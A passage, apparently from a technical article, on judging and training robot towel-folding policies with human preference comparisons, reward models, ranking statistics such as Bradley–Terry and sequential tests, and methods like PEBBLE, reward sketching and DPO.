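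Some warning signs can be found without raters. The developers can measure quantities such as contact time, number of folds and length of pauses, and look for clips where the usual relationship no longer holds. In a more general method, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the behaviour used for fitting from the new policy's behaviour, then used its outputs to estimate how different the two were. Hiding the food from the feeding reward model raised this estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. But a large difference is only a reason to look more closely, since a policy that has really improved will also behave differently.

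The developers can also look for the reward model's mistakes by steering the arm by hand through bad behaviour that might score well. For example, an operator could make the arm hold a towel for 16 seconds without folding it. If the model gives that clip a high score, the developers have found an error before any policy has learned to exploit it.

### What agreement in an ensemble can hide

Separately fitted reward models will never give exactly the same scores, so the developers should compare the spread of the ensemble's five scores for a P3 clip with the spread for unused P2 clips. P3 clips with an unusually wide spread need a human answer.

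The five models can agree and still be wrong, because they can all learn the same four-second pattern. If all 600 answers follow it, so does every sample of them. With the same inputs and the same penalty, all five models could give the slow clip about 3.8. Training against their average score would then encourage long contact, and no disagreement among the models would reveal the problem.

McKinney and colleagues did find a case in which an ensemble helped. In their two-room world, an agent earned reward for staying in one room, and most of the data came from that room. A single reward model sometimes gave a very high score to a place in the other room by accident, and new agents went there. Averaging five models reduced these accidental high scores, and every new agent did at least as well as the one that had supplied the data. Averaging works when the models make different mistakes, so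 it would not help with the towel pattern, where the data lead all the models to the same mistake.

The developers could make agreement between models more informative by deliberately fitting models that differ. One could be fitted only to images of the finished towel, and another to video of the whole movement. The first could not reward long contact directly, so the two would probably give different scores to an arm that held the towel without folding it.

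### Scoring both checkpoints with independent evaluators

Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last checkpoints twice, once with the reward model used in training and once with evaluators that played no part in it. The transfer ratio is the gain according to the independent evaluators divided by the gain according to the training reward model. In an invented case, the training model reports a gain of 1.5 standard deviations and the independent evaluators report 0.3:

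$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{independent}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}} = \frac{0.3}{1.5} = 0.2$$

The improvement measured by the independent evaluators is only a fifth of the apparent improvement, a ratio of 0.2. The ratio would be 1 if they measured all of the apparent improvement, and negative if they scored the policy lower after training.

Both gains must be on a common scale. Suppose the training model's average rises from 1.9 to 4.9 and an independent evaluator's average rises from 3.1 to 3.4. Dividing the raw gains gives 0.1, which has no useful meaning because the scales are unrelated. If the developers score the same old clips with both and find standard deviations of 2 and 1, dividing each gain by its standard deviation gives 1.5 and 0.3, as above. They should report both gains beside the ratio. If the training model's gain were only 0.05 and the evaluator's were 0.10, the ratio would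 be 2, which looks impressive but could easily be noise.

A low ratio can have causes other than over-optimisation. General video reward models did badly on towel folding in tests by Liang and colleagues, and an evaluator that gives a neat fold and a passable one the same score will miss a real improvement. Random noise also lowers the ratio. If half the variance in an evaluator's scores is noise, a true gain of 1 standard deviation appears as about 0.7. The developers can estimate roughly what ratio to expect by calculating it for P1 and P2 on unused clips, since raters have already compared those policies.

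A high ratio can also mislead, because independent evaluators may share the training model's errors. A second reward model fitted to the same 600 answers is hardly independent. Models from different laboratories may have been trained on the same recordings, or may all reward visible progress, like the three that gave high rewards to the robot that hit a bowl with a lid. Human raters are a better check, but they will share any error caused by the camera view.

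The developers also have to avoid using the independent evaluators to make later decisions. If they calculate the ratio for 20 checkpoints and keep the one with the best result, they have started to optimise against those evaluators and will need different ones to find out how much of the gain is real.

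## Comparing successive policies with new human judgments

The developers can avoid most of the reward model's mistakes by asking raters about P3 itself. They will then have answers from two rounds, perhaps months apart, and will want to treat them as a single record of progress.

### Putting two rounds on one scale

Suppose P2 beat P1 in 70 of 100 comparisons in the first round, and P3 beat P2 in 60 of 100 in the second. (All results for the towel arm in this section are invented.) The Bradley–Terry formula works for whole policies as it does for clips. Each policy gets one score $\theta$, and a win rate $w$ of A over B corresponds to a difference of

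$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

P2 therefore scores 0.85 above P1, and P3 scores 0.41 above P2. The answers determine only the differences between scores, so the fitting software has to set a zero point, usually by making each round's scores average zero.

| Scores | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −0.42 | 0.42 | |
| Round 2 | | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Round 2, raised by 0.63 | | 0.42 | 0.83 |

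P3 won, but comparing the first two rows directly would make it look worse than P2, at 0.20 against 0.42. Because P2 appears in both rounds, the developers can raise all the second-round scores by the amount that makes P2's two scores match. P3 then scores 1.25 higher than P1.

Scores from a reward model can also change their spread. Developers often rescale a model each time they refit it, so that its scores on the latest clips have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If all the clips have improved, the average is still zero. Careless raters also pull the scores closer together. The developers therefore need to estimate a stretch $a$ as well as a shift $b$:

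$$s_{\text{old}} = a\,s_{\text{new}} + b$$

Anchor clips, which are scored in both rounds, make it possible to convert new scores to the old scale. Suppose clips of a heap, a crooked fold and a straight fold scored −1.0, 0.2 and 1.4 in the first round and −0.7, −0.1 and 0.5 in the second. The old score is then $a$ times the new score plus $b$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.4$. A P3 clip with a new score of 0.6 has a score of 1.6 on the old scale, which puts it above the straight fold, whereas its raw score would have put it far below.

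One anchor can determine the shift but not the stretch, and anchors of nearly equal quality give a poor estimate of the stretch. The developers should choose about a dozen that range from bad to good. Raters must also compare some of them directly with P3 clips, because comparing the anchors only with each other gives no information about how they compare with P3's clips.

Sometimes no straight line fits. Suppose the heap and the straight fold get the same second-round scores as before, but the crooked fold drops to −0.4, which converts to −0.4 on the old scale instead of 0.2. The raters have become less tolerant of crooked edges, much as Torne and colleagues' annotators did once their robot folded shorts reliably, and shifting or stretching the scale can't correct for that. The developers can report how P3 does by the current standard, but to compare it with P1 and P2 by that standard, they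 have to ask current raters about P1 and P2 again.

Repeating old P1–P2 pairs is the simplest way to look for such a change. If raters chose P2 in 70 of 100 pairs the first time and 55 of 100 the second, the drop is 15 percentage points, plus or minus about 13. Some of the original raters should take part, because otherwise the developers can't tell whether raters changed their minds or the new raters have different tastes.

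### When an old video is a fair opponent

Replaying an old P1–P2 pair is fair if the two policies originally ran under the same conditions. Pairing a new P3 video with an old P2 video is riskier because someone may have moved the camera or replaced the gripper pads, and the towels may have softened in the wash. Developers can use a photograph to restore a starting position, but not a towel's stiffness. Raters who see a neater fold can't know that it is partly due to a softer towel.

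If P2's checkpoint still works, the developers should run it again beside P3. They can also measure the bias by asking raters to compare new recordings of P2 with old ones. Without bias, the new recordings should win about half the time. If they win 60 of 100 comparisons, then P3's 60% win rate against the old P2 videos may come entirely from the bias.

If P2 no longer runs, the developers can only compare against the old videos. They can put the camera and lights back where they were, use only pairs with matching towels and starting positions, and treat the result as weaker evidence.

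### When the results do not fit together

We can also use the results of the two rounds to predict P3's win rate against P1. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so P3's odds are $(70/30) \times (60/40) = 3.5$ to 1, or a win rate of 78%. Suppose the developers check this with 100 direct comparisons, and P3 wins only 55.

The difference in score is 0.20 according to the direct result and 1.25 according to the prediction. Each estimated difference has a variance of about $1/[n\,w(1-w)]$, so

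$$z = \frac{1.25 - 0.20}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{21} + \frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{24.75}}} = \frac{1.05}{0.36} \approx 2.9$$

If the model were right and the comparisons were independent, a gap this large would occur less than once in 200 attempts. The gap could have several explanations.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Raters' standards changed between rounds | Repeat some of the old P1–P2 pairs |
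| Some pairings used old videos and others new ones | Run P1 and P2 again beside P3, and compare old and new recordings of the same policy |
| The raters or the question changed | Give both groups the same pairs and the same question |
| The three pairings used different towels | Recalculate all three win rates on the same mix of towels |
| Raters weigh several criteria that no single score can combine | Ask the same people about all three pairings, with separate answers on edges, wrinkles and speed |
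| Many comparisons share a rollout, so $z$ is too high | Recalculate the uncertainty with the rollout as the unit |

Careless answers in the direct round are unlikely to explain the difference by themselves. Guessing pulls a win rate towards 50%, but raters would have to guess on about 82% of the pairs to turn 78% into 55%, and that much guessing would be obvious from their answers to pairs with a known correct choice.

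The gap can also appear when the raters are perfectly consistent and the mix of towels stays the same. In the next table, half the comparisons in each pairing use hand towels and half use bath towels. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for each type of towel.

| Pairing | Hand towels | Bath towels | All towels |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 over P1 | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| P3 over P2 | 95% | 25% | 60% |
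| P3 over P1 | 99.7% | 21% | 61% |

Each new policy is much better than the last on hand towels and worse on bath towels. The pooled win rates of 70% and 60% still predict that P3 will beat P1 78% of the time. The true rate is 61%, so 55 wins in 100 direct comparisons would not be surprising. The developers should report win rates for each type of towel. If they can't explain a gap like this, they should rely on the direct comparison of P3 and P1 and stop describing the three policies with one score each.

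### How many comparisons are enough

If P3 wins 60 of 100 comparisons with P2, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 69%, so P3 might be clearly better than P2 or practically equal to it. Even if P3's true win rate is 60%, a test with 100 comparisons will detect its lead only about half the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate $w$, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developers need about

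$$n = \left[\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5}\right]^2$$

independent comparisons. That is 194 for a win rate of 60% and 783 for 55%. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the work. Raters could watch 783 pairs of 20-second clips in less than nine hours. But if every pair needs two fresh rollouts of 90 seconds each, the robot has to run for 39 hours, without counting the time an operator spends laying out towels.

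Cutting many clips from each rollout or showing each pair to many people saves robot time, but it gives less information than the same number of answers about separate rollouts. Five clips from one rollout show the same towel and starting position, and often the same mistake. Five raters who watch the same pair can establish which of those two folds people prefer, but they are still judging only one attempt by each policy.

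A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of answers in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same group. Take the raters from earlier, who agree with each other 82% of the time. With a win rate of 60%, independent answers would disagree 48% of the time, but these raters disagree only 18% of the time, so $\rho = 1 - 0.18/0.48 = 0.625$. If five raters each judge the same 20 pairs, their 100 answers are worth about 29 independent ones, and the interval around 60% widens to roughly 42% to 78%. Even an unlimited number of raters would bring the total only to 32. For estimating a win rate, it is much better to have one rater on each of 100 pairs, with a few repeats to measure reliability.

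When answers share rollouts, the developers can calculate the interval by bootstrapping. They draw whole pairs of rollouts at random, with replacement, keep every answer about each pair, and calculate the win rate. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the win rates as the interval. If one P2 rollout was the opponent for several P3 rollouts, they should draw those comparisons as a single group.

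### RoboArena's ranking

RoboArena, by Atreya and colleagues, was the largest early attempt to rank real robot policies this way. It used the blind, matched pairs of rollouts described in the first section. For each comparison, a central server picked two of the seven policies at random and sent the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator then arranged a scene, chose a task and ran both policies. Afterward, the evaluator gave progress scores and a preference, and explained the preference in writing. Everyone used the same type of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table, but the tasks and scenes varied widely.

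That variety is a problem for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, as it was for the bath towels. A task that both policies complete easily, or that neither can do, gives little information about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assumed that each comparison belongs to one of $T$ hidden groups of tasks, and that A wins when it succeeds and B fails:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr]$$

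Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ is how much better or worse A does in that group than expected from its overall score $\theta_A$. An extended version handles ties. The fitting procedure uses only the preferences, and alternates between estimating which group each comparison probably belongs to and adjusting the scores accordingly.

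The model has many parameters to estimate from 612 comparisons. With seven policies and the default of 60 groups, there are 420 $\psi$ terms alone. A penalty keeps these terms small, so the overall ranking may still be sound, but I would not rely much on the estimates of any one group's difficulty or a policy's score within it.

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task after each comparison, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts. The average progress score of each policy gave an exhaustive ranking. The model with task groups came closer to this exhaustive ranking than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model or Elo, the chess system that updates both players' ratings after each game. All three came closer than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy.

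The comparison with conventional evaluation somewhat favored RoboArena, because the exhaustive ranking came from the same tasks, scenes and evaluators as RoboArena's preferences, while the conventional test used its own tasks. With only seven policies, the correlation can also change substantially if a couple of close pairs swap places. Finally, the exhaustive ranking measures progress rather than preference, and in 11% of comparisons the progress scores were equal or favored the policy the evaluator did not prefer.

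RoboArena has kept growing. *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a catalogue entry by the data vendor Claru, lists a release dated 17 July 2026 with 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 rollouts. A copy of RoboArena's own Hugging Face page lists an earlier release from February.

Even with more data, some positions on the leaderboard remain uncertain. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that people submit many policies but few people evaluate them, so confidence in a ranking can be low. It adds that the benchmark uses a single Franka arm and consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks. NVIDIA reports that rankings on its own benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. This supports the general order of the policies but would not help the towel developers much. Atreya and colleagues found that folding and draping remained difficult for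 the policies they tested.

### How stable a larger ranking is

For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Paid operators ran eight systems in homes, offices, factories and other everyday places. Their model gives every task its own difficulty $\beta_t$ instead of using hidden groups, and the chance that policy $p$ succeeds is $\sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t)$. Success by both policies is evidence that a task is easy, and failure by both is evidence that it is hard, but a preference alone cannot distinguish these cases.

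Each task appeared in only one comparison, so the estimate of its difficulty rests on two outcomes and the operator's difficulty rating from 1 to 10. Operators gave that rating in their report on the comparison, so those who had just watched two failures may have rated the task as harder than they otherwise would. The main ranking uses only success, but no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Both policies therefore probably failed in most pairs, which gives little evidence about which one is better.

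To test the ranking's stability, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems on each. For two of the robots, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For a cheaper arm, the SO-101, the figure was only 59%, compared with 50% for random rankings. The towel developers could run the same test by splitting days or towels instead of sites.

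The researchers also checked rankings from random subsets of the comparisons against the full ranking. Average agreement reached 90% at about 1,123 comparisons and 95% at about 4,755. These percentages measure the ranking's stability, not its accuracy, and high agreement is unsurprising at 4,755 comparisons, which are 83% of the full set. Choosing the most uncertain pairs of systems reached 90% with 400 to 500 comparisons, while uniform sampling needed roughly 1,000. The developers have much less to gain from choosing pairs this way because they have only three policies.

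A policy's place in a general ranking is also a poor guide to its performance on a specific job. Of the five policies trained on robot data, π0.5 ranked last on open-ended tasks with the Franka arm, but first after each had trained on 100 demonstrations of each of five set tasks. The tasks and starting checkpoints differed too, so the extra training may not fully explain the change. In a separate test, none of the five policies folded a towel with a humanoid robot in 25 attempts each, but their average progress ranged from 2% to 25%, a difference that success rates would not show.

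### Stopping early

Running robots is expensive, so developers want to stop as soon as it is clear which policy is better. But checking repeatedly with an ordinary significance test makes false winners more likely. If two policies are equally good and developers test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, they will find a false winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

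A sequential test lets evaluators check the results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for comparing success rates. The evaluator first sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of declaring a false winner. Before any trials begin, the software computes, for every possible count of successes, whether to declare a winner or continue. It spreads the allowed risk evenly over the trials and checks the rule against equally good policies at many different success rates.

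One of their experiments compared two checkpoints from the same training run on folding a red towel. The checkpoints succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have picked the later one after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum set in advance, and two other sequential methods would have taken 17 to 23. The 50 trials repeated only five starting arrangements ten times each, so the result applies most directly to those five. Across their experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods.

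Early stopping helps much less when policies have similar success rates. On a task with a carrot and a plate, none of the methods could distinguish success rates of 59% and 68%, or 68% and 76%, after 100 trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting gaps of this size would require a budget of about 500 trials.

STEP handles only success and failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to more detailed measures, such as partial progress. For preferences without ties, the developers can use the much older sequential probability ratio test. Suppose they care about a lead only if P3 would win at least 60% of the time. They start a total at zero, add $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ for each P3 win and subtract $\ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22$ for each loss. If the total reaches 2.77, they declare P3 better, and if it falls to −1.56, they stop without doing so.

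This rule has about a 5% chance of declaring P3 better when the policies are equal, and about an 80% chance when P3's true win rate is 60%. It takes around 66 comparisons on average in the first case and 95 in the second, while a fixed test with the same one-sided error rates needs about 153. If the true win rate is 55%, the rule will declare P3 better only about a third of the time, so stopping without a winner does not mean that the policies are equal. As before, the comparisons have to be independent.

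### Blind, randomised trials

No statistical test can correct for P3 always having run in the morning, when the light was better. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, describes a procedure that the towel developers could copy almost directly. The team divided its real-robot trials into bundles in which every policy ran once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. To reset the scene, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera picture lined up with a transparent image of the target arrangement.

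Randomising the order means that changes in light or wear on the robot don't consistently favour one policy. Blinding prevents evaluators from judging the new policy more leniently. Evaluations still need many trials, and the Toyota team ran 50 for each policy on each task in each set of conditions. The team also tried to make tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time, because it couldn't tell which policy was best from a task they all completed.

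The evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each rollout, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with individual answers in 6.3%. These rates are low, but the questions were fairly factual. Raters choosing the neater of two folds would probably disagree more often.

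The team used a sequential test for success rates and corrected for the number of policies. Comparing three policies takes three pairwise tests, so keeping the overall risk of a false difference at 5% means allowing each test a third of that, about 1.7%. The team applied this correction within each task but not across tasks, so anyone who searches a long list of tasks for one where the new policy wins will still find false differences. Developers will have the same problem if they divide their results by towel, criterion and rater until P3 comes out ahead somewhere.

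Even a flawless trial of this kind compares only particular checkpoints. The Toyota team notes that its uncertainty estimates don't account for randomness in training. To learn whether their new training method is better, and not just whether this P3 is, the developers have to train several policies with each method and compare them.

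## Using the comparisons to train the next policy

After the developers compare P3 with P2, they can also use the answers to train P4. But answers used to train a policy are no longer an independent test of it, so the developers need to know how each answer influences training.

### The training loop

In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at the same time. One ran the policy and adjusted it to earn more predicted reward, another sent pairs of clips to people, and another kept refitting the reward model to the answers. A real arm is too slow for this, so the towel developers would do better to work in rounds:

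1. Run the current policy and record its rollouts.
2. Ask raters to compare pairs of clips, including some from the new rollouts.
3. Refit the reward model to the old and new answers together.
4. Update the policy using the refitted model's scores.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

They also have to decide how many questions to ask in each round. If they ask them all at the start, the reward model gets no data about later behaviour, which is why agents trained only on early answers did poorly. If they wait, early training follows an almost arbitrary reward. Christiano and colleagues compromised. For the simulated robots, they collected 25% of the answers from an untrained policy, then let the rate of questions fall. After $T$ time steps, it was proportional to

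$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate therefore halves after two million steps and falls to a quarter after six million. If a run with 700 answers lasted 20 million steps, 175 answers would come before training, about 274 in the first five million steps, 118 in the next five million and 133 in the last ten million. People can follow such a schedule only roughly, and in one run the robot's progress was irregular because a contractor departed from it.

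Asking fewer questions in later rounds suits tasks where behaviour changes most at the start. Towel folding may need more answers later, since two neat folds are harder to tell apart than a fold and a heap. Asking roughly the same number of questions in every round seems safer.

### Rescoring old experience

Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning methods that learn only from the policy's latest behaviour, because these work better when the reward keeps changing. Such methods discard experience after using it, which is wasteful when the experience has to come from a real robot arm.

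*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses a robot's earlier experience to train its policy. The agent stores each step with its reward in a replay buffer and keeps learning from the whole buffer. However, each stored reward comes from whichever reward model was current at the time. Suppose an early model gave 0.8 per step to an arm that held a towel without folding it. Raters then reject several such clips, and the refitted model gives the same steps −0.3 (both numbers are invented). If the buffer still contains 0.8, the policy keeps learning to hold the towel. PEBBLE therefore rescores every stored step after each refit, which takes computer time but no robot time or human ratings.

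Rescoring substantially improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot, in ten runs with 1,400 answers. PEBBLE also starts with a period of exploration in which the agent seeks unfamiliar states, so the first clips show more varied behavior, and this improved performance further. A program supplied the answers in these tests. In a few other trials, the researchers judged the clips themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers. The 2017 method used 900 answers to teach a backflip, but nobody has compared the two methods on this task under controlled conditions.

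The towel developers should likewise keep the answers and videos permanently but treat scores as temporary. If they saved P2's scores from an earlier reward model, they need to rescore P2's clips with the current one before comparing P2's scores with P3's.

### Reward sketching on a real arm

People can also judge behaviour by drawing a curve over a single video. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) recorded everything a robot arm did above a basket of objects. Their archive of more than 400 hours included people steering the arm, random scripted movements and attempts by earlier policies.

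To specify a new task, a person scrolled through a video and drew a curve between 0 and 1 showing how close the robot was to the goal at each moment. A band at the top marked success. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute. The researchers collected curves for 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. The archive contained about 37,000 episodes for each set of objects, so each task's curves covered only 1.6% to 3.2% of the relevant episodes.

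Annotators generally agreed about which moments in a video were better, but they used the scale differently. The researchers therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of moments within each video. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at moment $q$ than at moment $t$, the loss for that pair was

$$\max\{0,\ \hat r(x_t) - \hat r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

where $x_t$ is what the robot observed at moment $t$. If the model gives 0.50 to $t$ and 0.55 to $q$, the order is right but the gap is too small, so the loss is 0.05. Another term encouraged rewards above 0.9 for successful moments and below 0.7 for the rest.

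A 20-second episode had 200 time steps, so one curve could order thousands of pairs of moments. But the ranking term never compares one video with another. If annotators marked both a neat fold and a crooked one as successful, the model would not learn from this loss which was better, so the towel developers would still need comparisons between videos.

The reward model then scored the whole archive, including episodes recorded for other tasks, and the researchers trained a policy on the scored recordings without running the robot. Early policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", undesirable behaviour that the model rewarded highly. The researchers ran the policies, had people draw curves for episodes where this happened, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. They usually needed two or three cycles. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the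 green object and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded.

In the final evaluation, a person rather than the reward model judged whether each attempt on the real robot succeeded. Every policy was tested on the same ten starting arrangements in each of three conditions. The normal condition used familiar objects, the hard one used more varied objects and positions, and the unseen one used green objects absent from training.

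| Recordings used to train the policy | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Archive without the random movements | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Recordings of the same task only | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |

The cloth policy succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts from varied starting positions.

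With ten attempts per condition, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so most of the small differences in the table could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the benefit of adding recordings from other tasks. For lifting, the policy trained on the whole archive succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, while the one trained only on lifting succeeded in none. However, the whole archive contains 193 hours of recordings and the lifting portion only 41, so the improvement may come from the amount of data as well as its variety.

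In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the reward model and the policy together on inserting a USB key. They started with 100 demonstrations with curves and added about 65 more curves during training. The policy's success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

### Fitting a reward model or training directly on preferences

Suppose the towel developers can't collect more answers and have to train P4 with the original 600. They could fit a reward model, freeze it and use it to score the archive. They could then imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high scores, or apply reinforcement learning to the recordings as Cabi and colleagues did.

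If the towel developers had a good simulator, they could also train the policy in it against the frozen reward model. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) did this for off-road navigation in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted a reward model to 350 human comparisons with reasons such as "safe clearance", then trained the policy on the task reward plus 0.2 times the learned reward. The success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. However, the test used only four simulated scenes, and the task reward still penalised collisions, so a policy could not gain much total reward by scoring well on the learned model while crashing. The towel developers have no comparable task reward for folding.

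Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no separate reward model. Training adjusts the policy itself so that it reproduces preferred behaviour better and rejected behaviour worse than a frozen copy of the original policy. With a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing random noise in steps, researchers can measure this from the error in predicting the noise. Let $d$ be the frozen copy's error on a recorded movement minus the new policy's error. A positive $d$ means that the new policy reproduces the movement better. The loss for a pair is

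$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(d_{\text{preferred}} - d_{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in RoboArena's formula and $\beta$ controls the strength of the comparison. At the start, both values of $d$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If they become −1 for the preferred movement and −3 for the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.13 with $\beta = 1$, even though the new policy reproduces both movements worse than before. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the policy is getting better at folding.

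*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* compares DPO with three related methods on a real cloth-folding robot. The researchers started from a policy trained on 100 neutral demonstrations. For each preferred folding style, they then used 60 demonstrations of that style and 60 of an unwanted style. RPO compares each wanted demonstration with all the unwanted ones in the same training batch and gives more weight to those with similar images. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each demonstration. RKO, the researchers' own method, combines RPO and KTO. The preference-trained policies, especially the RKO ones, folded better and needed fewer demonstrations than policies given ordinary fine-tuning on the wanted style.

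This is encouraging because the task is similar to towel folding, but the data are different. Each demonstration was meant to show a wanted or unwanted style. In a towel comparison, the preferred clip may only be the less bad of two failures, and DPO would still train the policy to favor it over the other. The rejected clip may contain 18 seconds of good folding and one slip. The developers would also need the robot's recorded observations and actions, not just the videos.

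### Conditioning a policy on judged quality

A policy can also learn from both good and bad attempts if each attempt has a score. It learns which actions go with which scores, and after training, the user requests high scores. Freeform Preference Learning, Torne and colleagues' method for the arm that folds shorts, includes the scores in the robot's instruction, with a separate number for each criterion, such as the wrinkles in the first fold, the final alignment and the speed. A score of 0 means average for the dataset, and 2 means two standard deviations above average.

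For shorts, the researchers used 138 demonstrations and collected 239 comparisons with ten criteria, drawing on 130 rollouts. Giving several answers about each pair took slightly more than half as much time per answer as giving one overall preference, because annotators did not have to watch new videos each time. These are the success rates on the real robot:

| Method | Shorts | Toast | Table setting | Cube in bowl | Average |
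|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 10% | 15% | 68% | 33% | 31% |
| Adding successful rollouts | 25% | 30% | 65% | 29% | 37% |
| Conditioning on one overall score, with extra pairs rated | 30% | 10% | 77% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 55% | 70% | 94% | 81% | 75% |

The average gain is large, but the result for shorts is less certain. With 20 rollouts per method, using separate criteria instead of one overall score improves the result for shorts by 25 percentage points, plus or minus about 30. The evidence for separate criteria therefore comes mostly from the other tasks.

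A simulated task with two objects helps distinguish the effect of conditioning from that of using separate criteria. When Torne and colleagues weighted imitation by the average score from their reward model, the policy succeeded 18% of the time. Conditioning on the separate scores from the same kind of model raised this to 84%. Conditioning on one overall score, learned from the same number of pairs, achieved 73%, so most of the gain on this task seems to come from conditioning. On the real robot, however, a single score helped little.

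Weighted imitation worked very well on Mao and colleagues' towel-folding robot, despite its weak results on the simulated dataset, which contained few complete successes. Mao and colleagues' recordings were mostly expert demonstrations. Weighting may work well when there are many good examples to favour, but the towel developers have to test this on their own data.

Conditioning can also combine qualities that never occurred together in the data. In another simulated task, the demonstrations included fast placement of a nut on the left peg but only slow placement on the right. The policy with separate scores learned to place it quickly on the right, taking about 35% less time than the policy with one overall score.

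Such a policy learns by imitating recorded actions, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model than one trained by reinforcement learning. It will still copy a bad clip that the reward model scored highly, and asking for scores far above any in the data may produce unpredictable behaviour. Torne and colleagues also collected new answers as their policies improved, so their real-robot results don't establish how useful 600 old answers would be.

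Two other systems collect or use preferences differently. *PrefPI* (2026) uses preferences to steer a policy beyond its original behaviour. Its initial policy barely threw an object, but by the 14th iteration it threw the object much farther. Such new behaviour is useful, but an old reward model is least reliable at judging it. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gets preferences from interventions during training on five real-robot tasks. When a person takes over, the system tries to locate the poor part of the robot's attempt and uses the intervention as evidence of what the person prefers. This requires no separate rating session, but someone has to supervise the robot.

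### Can the reward model train a new policy?

If P4 folds well after training on a reward model, that may not show that the model has captured what raters want, although Wan and colleagues list the resulting policy's performance as one of the main ways researchers validate an automatic judge. The policy and the reward model changed together, so training on a succession of imperfect models may have produced good behaviour that training on the final model alone could not.

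The retraining test checks for this by freezing the final reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues did with Atari games. McKinney and colleagues argue that if the new policy fails, the original method used preferences to learn a policy but did not really learn a reward function. That may be acceptable to someone who only needs the original policy, but it matters more to developers who want to train a different kind of policy or use the reward model as a judge.

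In their main experiment, described earlier, more practice between rounds of comparisons improved a simulated runner, HalfCheetah, but made the reward model worse at training new runners. For each amount of practice, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward model.

The researchers hypothesize that the longer practice left too few comparisons of poor running. That would explain why only the new policies did worse, since they start out running poorly and the original policy was already past that stage.

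The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because extra practice changed more than the proportion of good clips. A more direct test would keep the practice fixed and replace some good clips with bad and mediocre ones. The labels were also synthetic, drawn by a program from the Bradley–Terry model using the true reward, so they contained random errors but not the errors people make when they misunderstand the task or are fooled by the same illusion. The runner's true reward was close to a linear function of its inputs, which is far simpler than the judgment needed to assess cloth from video.

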